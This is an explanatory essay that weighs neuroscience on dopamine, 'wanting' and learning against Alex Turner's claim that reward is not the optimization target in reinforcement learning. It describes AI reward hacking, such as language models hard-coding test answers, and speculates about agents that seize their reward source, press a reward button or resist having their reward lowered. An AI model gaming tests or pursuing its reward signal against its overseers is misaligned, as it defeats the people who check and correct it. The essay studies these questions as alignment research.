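# What the brain's separation of wanting from learning implies for the claim that reward is not the optimization target

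## What do reward, value and wanting mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes in ways that make high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers call that number reward. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same word for food, drink, sex and drugs, and for the brain activity that goes with getting them. Reinforcement learning and the study of the brain and behavior have borrowed from each other for decades.

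In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that reward shapes the computations inside an agent but does not by default become what the agent pursues. His argument relies partly on an account of how human motives form. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, and his collaborators argue that the brain computes motivation separately from reward learning. If they are right, does that strengthen or weaken Turner's claim?

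The separation of wanting from learning could support Turner's view or weaken it. If one process teaches the animal and another motivates it, the teaching signal need not be what the animal is after, and Turner's view gains support. But Turner also claims that past reinforcement builds the motives. A brain that can produce a new motive on the spot, from the present state of the body, has at least some motives that reinforcement did not build in that way. Weighing these two possibilities requires distinguishing several things that people often call by the same word, both in ordinary speech and in scientific writing.

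### Agents, policies and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop between an agent and its environment. The agent keeps an internal state, which summarizes its situation. Its policy uses that state to choose an action, such as a move in a chess program. The environment then sends back an observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop repeats.

The reward signal is the number that the learning algorithm uses to update the agent. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Murphy gives the standard formulation, in which the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards. This defines the problem the engineer sets and how to judge a solution. It doesn't settle whether the trained policy contains anything that represents the reward, let alone aims at it. The program can keep playing chess after training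 ends and the engineer switches the reward off.

Most of the time the reward signal carries little information about how things are going. A chess player who is a rook ahead on move 20 has received nothing yet. What has changed is the outlook, and a value function puts a number on the outlook: it is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation or plan. In the usual notation the quantity it estimates is

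V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

where r₀ is the reward on the present step, r₁ the reward on the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies three steps ahead adds 0.73 to the value of the present situation.

When a reward comes late, a learning algorithm faces the problem of credit assignment, which is how to determine which earlier computations to strengthen or weaken. A chess game may last forty moves but give only one reward at the end, such as 1 for a win. That reward doesn't show which of the winner's moves were good and which were blunders that the opponent missed. The simplest policy-gradient methods make every action in a winning game somewhat more likely, including the blunders, and rely on thousands of games to average out the mistakes. Other algorithms pass credit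 backward through a value function, as the next part of this section explains. In either case, the update changes the computations that the algorithm credits for the action, and those need not have anything to do with reward.

Algorithms also differ in whether they learn how the world works. A model-free learner stores how well actions or situations have turned out in the past and acts on that. A model-based learner learns what leads to what and uses this to predict outcomes. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* adds that the model-based learner combines these predictions with separately learned information about what the outcomes are currently worth. Suppose a man walks to the same bakery every morning and hears from a neighbor that it has closed. A model-based learner in his place would change its route at once, while a purely model-free one would keep walking to the bakery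 until some wasted trips had weakened the habit.

### The prediction error

Psychology and machine learning both came to the view that surprise drives learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces part of that history to blocking, an effect the psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats in the 1960s. Once an animal has fully learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside the first. The second cue also comes just before the outcome every time, so closeness in time is not enough to produce learning. The first cue already leads the animal to expect the outcome, so there is no surprise to drive learning about the second.

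In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this idea into temporal-difference learning, which updates predictions from one moment to the next. It uses the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward that the agent had predicted:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives on this step, V(now) is the value of the situation the agent is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the one it enters. The agent then corrects its estimate for the situation it has left by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

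V ← V + αδ

Suppose a reward of 1 always follows a tone. Let α be 0.1, start the tone's value at 0, and let each trial end with the reward, so that V(next) is 0. On the first trial δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the tone's value rises by a tenth of that, to 0.10. On the second trial the agent already expects 0.10, so the error is 0.90 and the value rises to 0.19. After n trials the value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.65 after ten.

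| Trial | Reward | Value before | Error δ | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

The reward stays at 1 throughout while the error shrinks toward zero. If the reward fails to come on the eleventh trial, δ = 0 − 0.65 = −0.65 and the value falls to 0.59. An error can also occur when no reward is due. Suppose that after the ten trials the experimenter puts a light before the tone. When the tone replaces the light, r is 0, but the tone already has a value of 0.65. Taking γ as 1 for simplicity, δ = 0 + 0.65 − 0 = 0.65, and the light acquires a value of 0.065 even though it has never come directly before a reward. Temporal-difference learning assigns credit this way, passing value back from the reward to the tone and from the tone to the light.

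The tone's 0.65 is a cached value, meaning that it is stored from past experience and changes only through further learning. Neither equation includes hunger or thirst. If the reward is water and the agent has just quenched its thirst, the tone keeps its value of 0.65 until new trials with a smaller r lower it. Real animals sometimes behave differently, and Berridge bases much of his case against a purely cached account of motivation on these exceptions.

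### Three things that "reward" can mean in a brain

Unlike a computer program, a brain has no line of code that holds the reward signal. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* attributes some of the confusion in the field's history to loose use of the word "reward", which can refer to at least three different things.

One is the brain's innate evaluation of an outcome, such as that sugar is good and a burn is bad. This is the nearest counterpart of r, because it supplies a standard that the animal did not have to learn. The match is loose, however, because many systems in the brain assess food, temperature, pain or company, and they probably don't all feed into a single number. Their evaluations also depend on the body's state. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, gives the standard examples that food is more rewarding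 to a hungry animal and that even nasty seawater tastes good to one short of sodium. An engineer, by contrast, usually fixes the reward function before training starts.

Another candidate is the dopamine error signal. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release across large parts of the brain. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, describes how many of these neurons respond with a short burst when a reward is better than predicted, a dip when it is worse, and no change when it is exactly as predicted. This pattern resembles δ. It differs from r, as the table shows, because the same drop of juice can cause a burst after a low prediction and a dip after a high one. Dudhabhate and Costa count the resemblance to δ among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they also describe dopamine neurons that do not fit it and think the field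 will probably move to a different or much amended theory. Even so, an error signal, if the brain has one, differs from the evaluation that feeds into it.

Pleasure and dopamine seem to be separate, although until the late 1980s Berridge and most of his colleagues thought they were part of the same process. Rats with almost no dopamine left still showed normal pleasure reactions to sugar. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes another problem with the older view. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more reactive, so if dopamine were pleasure, addicts should enjoy each dose more and need less of the drug, which is the opposite of what addiction looks like.

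In *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, Dayan (2022) treats pleasure as a provisional estimate of what a good is worth in the long run, not simply a report of the innate evaluation. We taste sweetness well before the body can tell whether the food was nourishing, and a learner that had to wait for that result would find it hard to work out what led to it, which is the credit-assignment problem. Dayan compares the early pleasure to potential-based shaping in reinforcement learning, where the learner receives a bonus in advance that is later subtracted. The bonus speeds up learning without changing which behavior is best, because it cancels out in the end.

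*Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* addresses the same question by measuring how good people feel during a learning task. The best account of the data combined reward, prediction error and comparison with outcomes that might have happened instead. Reward here depends only on the size of the outcome, while prediction error also depends on expectation, so the same outcome should feel worse to someone who had expected more. Because feelings reflected all three, they are a poor measure of any one of them.

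So the statement that people do not pursue reward can mean at least three things. If reward means the things that innate evaluation favors, such as food and warmth, the statement is false, because people plainly pursue many of them. If it means bursts of activity in midbrain neurons, the statement is mostly true, because hardly anyone sets out to produce them. If it means pleasure, the statement belongs to an old philosophical dispute about whether people ultimately act for the sake of pleasure, which the dopamine recordings do not settle.

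### "Wanting", "liking" and the two versions of the split

In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) divide reward differently, into "liking", "wanting" and learning. They hold that each can change without the others.

"Liking" is an animal's pleasure reaction when it receives a reward. The quotation marks mean that the reaction is measurable and may or may not come with a conscious feeling. Berridge's laboratory measures it from facial expressions. Human infants lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape and shake their heads at a bitter one, and rats share some of these expressions.

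"Wanting", or incentive salience, is the motivational pull of a reward or its cue, as distinct from pleasure and predicted value. It makes a cue catch the animal's attention and draws the animal toward it, often in a brief surge that fades soon after the cue has gone. Berridge contrasts it with wanting in the everyday sense, which rests on memory and on beliefs about which action leads to which result. Someone who puts bread on tomorrow's shopping list wants it in the everyday sense, while someone who smells bread from the street and enters the shop before thinking about it is showing incentive salience. The two usually occur together, so it took experiments to tell them apart.

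The remaining component, learning, covers associations between cues and what follows them, as well as the explicit expectations that a person or animal forms about rewards.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, restate the division in economic terms. Remembered utility is how good a reward was, predicted utility is how good one expects it to be, experienced utility is how good it turns out to be, and decision utility is how strongly it moves one to act. "Wanting" is decision utility triggered by a cue. In a sensible agent, it would follow predicted utility closely. Zhang and colleagues think the two can diverge, and their main example is an addict who encounters a drug cue and feels a powerful urge to take the drug while expecting little pleasure from it and wishing to abstain.

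The dispute is over whether "wanting" is anything more than V in the equations above. In an earlier model by the neuroscientists Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague, the pull of a cue is simply the cached value that prediction errors have built up. Zhang and colleagues reply that the pull depends on both the cached value and the state of the body. They also separate "wanting" from model-based planning, so on their account the brain runs three systems side by side: cached habits, deliberate expectations and cue-triggered "wanting".

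The claim that wanting and learning are separate has two versions. In the dopamine version, animals need dopamine to want rewards but not to learn about them. In the computational version, the brain computes motivation at the moment of choice from what the animal has learned and the current state of its body, regardless of which chemical carries the result.

Either version can be true without the other. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005) discusses mice that learned where to find food in a maze while their brains contained no dopamine, which is evidence for the dopamine version. But it leaves open how the mice's brains computed motivation once dopamine returned. If they read out a cached value, as they might have, the dopamine version would be true and the computational version false. The model in *Reward Bases* learns from prediction errors of the kind usually attributed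 to dopamine, yet it can raise the value of a salt cue as soon as the body runs short of salt. If brains work like that, the dopamine version is false, because dopamine drives learning, but the computational version is true, because motivation depends on a computation made at the time of choice. Artificial agents have no dopamine, so only the computational version could apply to them directly.

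## What does "reward is not the optimization target" claim, and which parts rest on the brain?

Many researchers on the AI Alignment Forum expected that a sufficiently capable program trained by reinforcement learning would end up pursuing its reward signal. Some predicted disaster, because a program that aims to keep its reward high would have reason to seize whatever produces the reward and stop anyone from lowering it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), published on the forum, Turner argues that this expectation misunderstands what reward does during training.

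"Reward is not the optimization target" defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward with the task left undone to having the task done without reward. A robot that has earned a lot of reward by tidying rooms is not a reward optimizer if it would rather tidy the next room for no reward than take the reward and leave the mess. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent can meet it without containing any representation of reward.

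### Pizza, trash and a button

Turner introduces the argument with the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the first bite releases reward in the brain. This triggers credit assignment, which picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite and makes them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts might be that the friends are good company, that the shop is close, or that it is time to take out a wallet. Because none of them is about reward, the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza with friends but no more inclined to seek reward as such.

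In a variant of the story, the diner is thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be, or even about setting off the brain's reward circuitry. Credit assignment then strengthens these thoughts because they helped cause the bite. Repeated often enough, this could produce someone who acts for the sake of reward, and eventually a wireheader, who pursues the reward signal itself instead of the things it was meant to track. Turner accepts that reinforcement can create a reward optimizer, but argues that the most direct route starts from an agent that already acts partly for reward, and that most agents don't start there.

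Turner argues that the word "reward" makes it seem obvious that a trained agent would seek reward, and he proposes "cognition-updater" instead. In his example, a human trains a robot by pressing a cognition-updater button whenever it drops trash into a can. The robot's network is processing trash, arms and cans as it works, so each press strengthens its routines for spotting and grabbing trash. Later the robot learns that the button triggers these updates. It seems natural that the robot would want to press the button if we say it delivers "reward", but it is hard to see why a robot trained to pick up trash would want an update that makes it press more buttons in future.

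Renaming the signal removes a misleading suggestion, but it doesn't show what the robot has learned to pursue. The button press follows every successful trip to the can, so the robot might have learned to pursue the press itself. Turner replies that if the training room had blue walls, nobody would expect the robot to put trash away in order to see them, so why expect it to do so for reward? But an engineer can change the walls from one room to the next, while reward still follows every success, which weakens the comparison. Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, writes in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that after a few early successes an agent might want the task done, the reward, or both, and that it is hard to predict which. Byrnes would soften Turner's claim that the agent won't try to maximize reward, saying only that it won't necessarily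 do so.

### One update worked by hand

In a note added in September 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, and names REINFORCE and PPO as examples. REINFORCE is simple enough to work through by hand, and *Small steps no more* (2025) gives its exact update rule for the simplest case, in which an agent picks one of a few actions, receives a reward and starts again.

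The agent stores a number θ for each action, which acts as a preference. It turns these preferences into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / (sum of e^θ(b) over all actions b)

Suppose it then samples action a and receives a reward R. With a step size η, the update is

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η(1 − π(a))R

θ(b) ← θ(b) − ηπ(b)R, for every other action b

Suppose the robot can either put the trash in the can or leave it on the floor. Its preferences for both actions start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. By chance the robot uses the can, and the human gives it a reward of 1. With η = 1, the preference for the can becomes 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.50) × 1 = 0.5, and the preference for the floor becomes 0 − 1 × 0.50 × 1 = −0.5. The probability of using the can rises to e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.73.

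A different reward would have changed the size or direction of the step:

| Reward for using the can | New preference for the can | New probability of using the can |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 |

R appears only in the two update rules. The softmax formula, which chooses the action, uses only the preferences. The robot could therefore keep acting without any reward, like the chess program in the previous section.

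The preferences also don't predict reward. A cached value, such as the tone's in the previous section, settles at the size of the reward. But if the robot keeps using the can for a reward of 1, the probability of choosing it climbs from 0.73 to 0.82 and then to 0.87, and the preference for it keeps growing by smaller and smaller amounts, without an upper limit.

A large network can represent much more than two stored numbers can, though. When REINFORCE trains a network, it changes whichever weights make the chosen action more likely, and these could include weights that carry predictions about reward. The arithmetic therefore proves that a policy need not represent reward, but not whether a given network will.

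Turner revised the essay in November 2022. The original version stated that, in policy-gradient methods, reward strengthens the computations that came before it. Turner now writes that this is not true in general, and makes the weaker claim that training raises the probability of certain kinds of actions in certain kinds of situations. An update can also build something new, as in the essay's example of an agent that already runs from wolves, is frightened by a bear, and learns from the update to run from large furry animals. The essay still relies on the original assumption for the brain, since in its pizza story reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it.

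Wei Dai, another commenter on *Reward is not the optimization target*, describes what could go wrong if engineers do feed the reward to the policy as an input. A curious agent notices that one of its inputs rises and falls with its own behavior, and considers trying to raise it. A small change that made the agent more willing to try would earn more reward, so training would seem to favor that change. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope replies that a policy-gradient method can't look ahead in this way. If the agent never acts on the idea, no reward arrives to strengthen it.

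### The replies on convergence and selection

Pope's reply depends heavily on what the agent tries, and so does Turner's answer to a mathematical objection. The objection is based on proofs that many reinforcement learning algorithms, under certain conditions, converge to a policy that maximizes reward. If pressing the button brings more reward than tidying, a robot trained by such an algorithm should end up pressing it.

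Turner's counterexample uses value iteration, an algorithm that stores a value for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. Suppose cocaine would be enormously rewarding but is on the other side of the world. After enough passes, being at the airport gains a high value, and then so does being at the front door, so the resulting policy is to travel across the world for cocaine. Human learning doesn't force everyone to do this. Turner concludes that the conditions of the theorems fail in real life, because an agent that tried every action even once would soon kill itself.

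The conditions are more realistic for the two-action robot. *Small steps no more* proves that the REINFORCE rule above converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant step size, if there are finitely many actions and no two have the same average reward. Part of the proof depends on the factor (1 − π(a)), which approaches 0 as an action's probability approaches 1. The agent therefore commits to that action more and more slowly and never stops sampling at least one alternative.

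Suppose the option of leaving trash on the floor is replaced by pressing the button, which gives a reward of 10, while using the can gives 1. By the theorem, the robot will eventually press the button almost every time. It would then get reward without doing the task, as a reward optimizer would, even though it contains only two numbers. If the two options start out equally likely and η = 1, a single press changes the preferences to 5 and −5 and raises the probability of pressing again above 0.9999.

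For policy-gradient methods, then, Turner's reply to the theorems depends on limited exploration. It works if the robot rarely or never reaches the button during training, but not if the button is just another option alongside the can. Turner accepts this. Asked what would happen if the robot hit the button by accident early on, Turner advises keeping it out of reach until the robot can model the effects of pressing it. By then, Turner argues, a robot that cares about trash would avoid the button for that reason. The same argument comes up again with the question of why people avoid wireheading.

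Another objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes directly and through relatives. Yet it produced people who care about food, sex and their children, and who seldom try to maximize copies of their genes. Selecting for something therefore doesn't guarantee agents that pursue it, though we can't tell from this one example how likely selection is to produce such agents in other cases.

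Turner adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always comes with it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object in training, then training selects as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the goal.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI systems from human feedback, objects in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward rarely matches the task exactly, because human graders make mistakes. In his view, an agent that understands the world well and picks the actions it expects to earn reward will therefore tend to outscore one that tries to do the task, and training should favor it over time. Byrnes answers that a small advantage in score need not be decisive, because training also has other biases, such as regularization, which penalizes some kinds of solution.

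*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this disagreement into a toy mathematical model. On each attempt at a task, the simulated agent either reasons about reward or doesn't. Both approaches can improve with practice, and the one that earns more reward becomes more common. What the agent learns on one task partly carries over to similar tasks. A wider variety of training tasks makes reasoning about reward more likely to take over, even when it starts out rare, provided that it brings an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills. But an agent that memorizes the right action for every task can earn the maximum reward without representing reward.

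*Physics of RL* concedes that several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. One is that an agent that gets better at a task without thinking about reward gets no better at it when it does think about reward. Still, the model shows what Turner and Christiano would need to measure: how often an agent initially reasons about reward, how much this reasoning helps, and how well it transfers.

### Three claims under one title

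By 2025, users and researchers had often caught language models cheating on tasks, for instance by writing the tests' expected answers directly into a program's code. People asked Turner whether this showed that reward was the optimization target. Turner replied that December with *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). Such cheating is specification gaming, which means scoring well by an unintended solution, whereas the 2022 essay was about agents that pursue the reward signal itself. Turner also separates three claims that the earlier essay had conflated.

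One is that reward is not the optimization target by definition. The standard formulation of the agent's goal, as maximizing reward, is easy to misread as a description of what a trained agent pursues. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, suggests distinguishing the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy it produces. The claim is then hard to dispute. In the two-action example, REINFORCE adjusts the policy to increase reward, but the policy itself consists of two preferences that don't refer to reward.

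Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thinks that paper had already made the basic point of *Reward is not the optimization target*. The point also settles less than some readers assumed. In a review of the post, Olli Järviniemi agrees that it isn't true by definition that agents maximize reward, but thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely in practice.

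Turner also claims that, in realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, whereas Turner sees a reward function as closer to a training schedule. The main evidence is reward shaping, the practice of giving extra reward for progress. An untrained trash robot would almost never reach the can by chance, so an engineer might give it 0.1 for each step toward the can. These rewards help the robot learn, but they don't mean the engineer considers ten steps as good as a clean floor.

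Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replies that engineers often do write reward functions as objectives. He adds that AIXI, an idealized and purely theoretical agent, could pursue such an objective directly. Turner agrees about AIXI but doubts that any real training process leads to it. They are partly talking about different things, because a reward function can express what an engineer hopes for without describing what the trained agent will want.

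The remaining claim is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize the reward signal. Turner does expect generally intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values concerning reward. In the 2025 essay, he considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, but he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. The claims about definitions and goals do not depend on this prediction.

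### What the argument assumes about brains

The pizza story works only if reward in the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives a social example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward center becomes active. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a lasting influence on later decisions, which Turner and Pope call a shard.

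Turner also assumes that people's present motives come from past reinforcement. The 2022 essay describes caring about dogs as a value that people learn through deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning in a many-layered network). This assumption is broader than the one that reward strengthens the thoughts before it, which could be true even if some motives came from another source, such as instinct or the body's current needs.

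Finally, Turner treats people as reinforcement learners who mostly do not become reward optimizers. This argument concerns whatever trains a single brain over a lifetime, so neuroscience can bear on it directly. The point about evolution concerns selection for genetic fitness over many generations.

| Turner's claim | Support that doesn't involve brains | Assumptions about brains |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is not the target by definition | A policy can be trained by reward without representing it | None |
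| Reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings | Engineers reward steps that have no worth in themselves | None |
| Trained systems will not primarily optimize the reward signal | Agents explore only part of what they could do, and other things accompany reward | Reward strengthens earlier thoughts; motives come from past reinforcement; people are reinforcement learners who mostly avoid reward optimization |

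Researchers can test the prediction directly on trained systems, so it doesn't strictly require the assumptions about brains either. But those assumptions give a reason to expect a particular result before testing. If reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, and motives come only from what reward has strengthened, then an agent that rarely thinks about reward should rarely come to pursue it. People are the only available example of general intelligence that might have developed this way.

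But the human example also counts against Turner's claim. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* names people as the strongest remaining evidence that agents can come to value reward for its own sake, because some people seem to value it strongly and many seem to value it weakly. How much this matters depends on what counts as reward in a brain. In a footnote, Turner imagines offering someone either pizza without the pleasure of eating it or the pleasure without the pizza, and guesses that most people would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry.

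That is almost the same choice that defines a reward optimizer. If pleasure is the brain's reward signal, then Turner's guess implies that most people behave like reward optimizers, at least about pizza. In the same footnote, Turner admits not knowing how pleasure relates to reward prediction error, but doubts that they are the same. The rats in the previous section suggest that this doubt is justified, at least if dopamine carries the error, because they showed normal pleasure reactions with almost no dopamine. In that case, people's taste for pleasure would not show that they pursue their reward signal, and Turner could not argue that they don't pursue it from the fact that many people put their friends or their work ahead of pleasure.

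Christiano doubts that people are a good model for trained programs. In an exchange with Byrnes below the essay, Christiano argues that the human brain does much besides search for behavior that gets high reward, and that these other processes have a large effect on people's goals. For example, Christiano doubts that the fear of death or the wish for one's children to succeed comes from reinforcement alone. Byrnes agrees that the reward function isn't the only influence, but thinks it has an outsized effect on people's goals. If Christiano is right, people may fail to become reward optimizers because of something that a trained program lacks.

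The assumption that reward strengthens earlier thoughts is easier to examine in animals, because it requires some signal in the brain to play the role of R in the update rule. Dopamine is the leading candidate. The dopamine version of the split between wanting and learning holds that animals can learn about rewards without dopamine. If so, the pizza story needs a different signal to strengthen the earlier thoughts.

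## Does dopamine make animals want, learn, or both?

Dopamine could make rewards pleasant, teach animals about them, or make animals want them. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) considered all three possibilities and made the first full case for wanting over the other two. Part of the evidence came from rats that had lost up to 99 percent of the dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine and helps select actions. When an injection made these rats ill after a sweet taste, they learned to dislike the taste just as well as healthy rats did.

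But learning to dislike a taste may work differently from learning about a reward. To test reward learning, researchers need animals that have no dopamine but still find and eat food. This is difficult because animals without dopamine hardly move.

### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington engineered mice whose dopamine neurons lack an enzyme they need to make dopamine. Without treatment, the mice starve even with tasty food in front of them. A daily injection of L-dopa, which their neurons convert into dopamine, gets them eating and moving for a few hours. Experimenters can therefore choose whether a mouse has dopamine during a session. Caffeine also makes the mice move and eat, but it blocks receptors for a different chemical, adenosine, and leaves them without dopamine.

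Siobhan Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, used the two drugs to separate what a mouse has learned from what it does. (Berridge's co-author, Terry Robinson, is a different researcher.) The mice had to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze. In the first experiment, mutant mice on L-dopa performed much like normal mice, so growing up without dopamine had not made them unable to do the task.

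In the second experiment, the researchers gave the mutants saline, caffeine or L-dopa before training. The mice on caffeine chose between the arms at random, as if they had learned nothing. When they entered the arm with the food, they ate it, although they took about three times as long to approach it as the mice on L-dopa. On a later day the researchers gave these mice L-dopa, and from the first trial they preferred the arm with the food about as strongly as mice that had trained with dopamine.

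The mice can't have learned the preference that day, because it appeared on the first trial. The L-dopa can't have supplied it either, since the drug carries no information about which arm holds the food. The mice must have learned the location while their brains contained virtually no dopamine. They had lacked something to turn this knowledge into a choice, which Robinson and colleagues identify as wanting. Berridge drew the same conclusion in the commentary *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine*.

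This leaves some room for doubt, because the mutants need L-dopa every day to survive. Dopamine therefore normally returns to their brains after training, and other experiments suggest that dopamine released soon after a session can help stabilize a memory. Mice that grow up without dopamine might also develop unusual ways of learning. But the mice can't have learned where the food was from a burst of dopamine when they found it, because they had no dopamine to release.

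Two other experiments also suggest that the mutants can learn about rewards. In 2003 Cannon and Palmiter let them choose between a spout of sugar water and a spout of plain water. Without L-dopa the mutants drank very little, but they took as large a share from the sugar spout as normal mice did. This is weaker evidence of learning than the maze, since a mouse might drink more from a spout just because of how the water tastes at that moment. *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice* (2005) used a test in which mice repeatedly receive a drug in one chamber and an inactive injection in another. The mutants came to prefer the chamber where they had received morphine, so they had learned to associate a place with a reward.

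### A task the mice did not learn

The same laboratory got a different result when it replaced the maze with levers. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) gave ten mutant mice L-dopa and trained them to press either of two levers for food. They then changed the rules so that only the lever under a pair of blinking lights delivered food, and pressing the other one stopped all food for 20 seconds. Five of the mice kept getting L-dopa before each session, while the other five got caffeine.

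Over 12 daily sessions, the mice on L-dopa pressed the correct lever more and more, while the mice on caffeine never came to prefer it. As in the maze experiment, the researchers then gave all the mice L-dopa to see whether the caffeine group had learned something it hadn't shown. If it had, these mice should have strongly preferred the correct lever on the first day. Instead they improved gradually over the next 12 sessions, though faster than the L-dopa group had at the start. They may have learned a little on caffeine, but the evidence for this is much weaker than in the maze.

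Robinson and colleagues suggest that this kind of learning may require dopamine, or that the mice may have cared so little about the food that they missed the chance to learn. Mice on L-dopa went to the food tray within about five seconds of pressing the lever, whereas mice on caffeine wandered around the chamber first, and took longer as the days went by. A longer gap between the press and the food makes it harder to connect the two, which is the credit-assignment problem, so poor motivation might have made learning more difficult.

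The researchers also used a virus to restore dopamine mainly to the upper part of the striatum. This was enough for the mice to learn the task as well as normal mice. But it also made them as willing as normal mice to work for food that took many presses to earn, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

The difference between the maze and the levers matters for Turner's argument. A mouse can succeed in the maze by knowing where the food is. The lever task seems closer to the pizza story, in which a reward makes a person more likely to repeat the decisions that led to it. Animals may therefore be able to learn facts about rewards without dopamine but need it to strengthen actions. This experiment alone can't establish that, because it had only five mice in each group and its results have two plausible explanations.

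### Mice with too much dopamine

If dopamine teaches, we might expect extra dopamine to speed up learning. In 2003 Peciña and colleagues, including Berridge, tested mice with about a tenth of the usual amount of the protein that clears dopamine from the space between neurons, so dopamine builds up there. When running down a runway to a sweet reward, these mice left the start box sooner than normal mice, paused less and turned back less often. But their facial expressions showed no more "liking" than those of normal mice when sugar solution was put directly into their mouths.

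The mice also mastered the runway faster, which could mean that they learned faster or were more motivated. Later experiments with the same strain favor motivation. The mice worked harder for food, but they were no quicker to learn to press a lever for it, or to approach a dish when a cue signaled food. They also didn't form stronger habits, since after eating as much of one food as they wanted, they were as quick as normal mice to stop pressing the lever for it.

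This is good evidence that dopamine can increase wanting without increasing pleasure. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the mutation raises the general level of dopamine all the time, whereas the reward prediction error is supposed to consist of brief bursts and dips. A higher background level need not make the bursts bigger. Berridge acknowledges this difference. Still, if extra dopamine doesn't make these mice learn more, extra learning can't explain why they pursue rewards so eagerly.

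### Approaching the cue or the food

Normal rats provide another way to separate wanting from learning. In a standard experiment, a metal lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds, and then a food pellet drops into a dish. The rat gets the food whatever it does. After training, some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever when it appears and sniff or bite it. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the dish and wait for the food. A third group alternates between the two.

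*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reviews evidence that sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn equally well that the lever predicts food. As sign-trackers learn, the burst of dopamine moves from the food to the lever, as temporal-difference learning predicts. But in goal-trackers it stays with the food, even though they have learned to expect it. If the burst at the lever simply reflected the prediction of food, it should appear in both groups.

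According to Heck and colleagues, drugs that block dopamine receptors prevent rats from developing sign-tracking but spare goal-tracking. Damage to the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, has the same effect, as does briefly silencing dopamine neurons while the lever is present. On Berridge's account, sign-trackers come to "want" the lever itself, while goal-trackers treat it only as a signal that food is coming.

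Blocking dopamine also affects behavior after training. When researchers injected a dopamine blocker into the nucleus accumbens of rats that had already learned to sign-track, the behavior fell most sharply on the first trial. If the drug had only weakened a teaching signal, sign-tracking should have faded gradually as new prediction errors lowered the value of the lever. The immediate drop suggests that dopamine was helping to produce the behavior at the time. A large enough dose of a blocker given throughout the brain reduces goal-tracking as well as sign-tracking, but it also makes rats move less in general.

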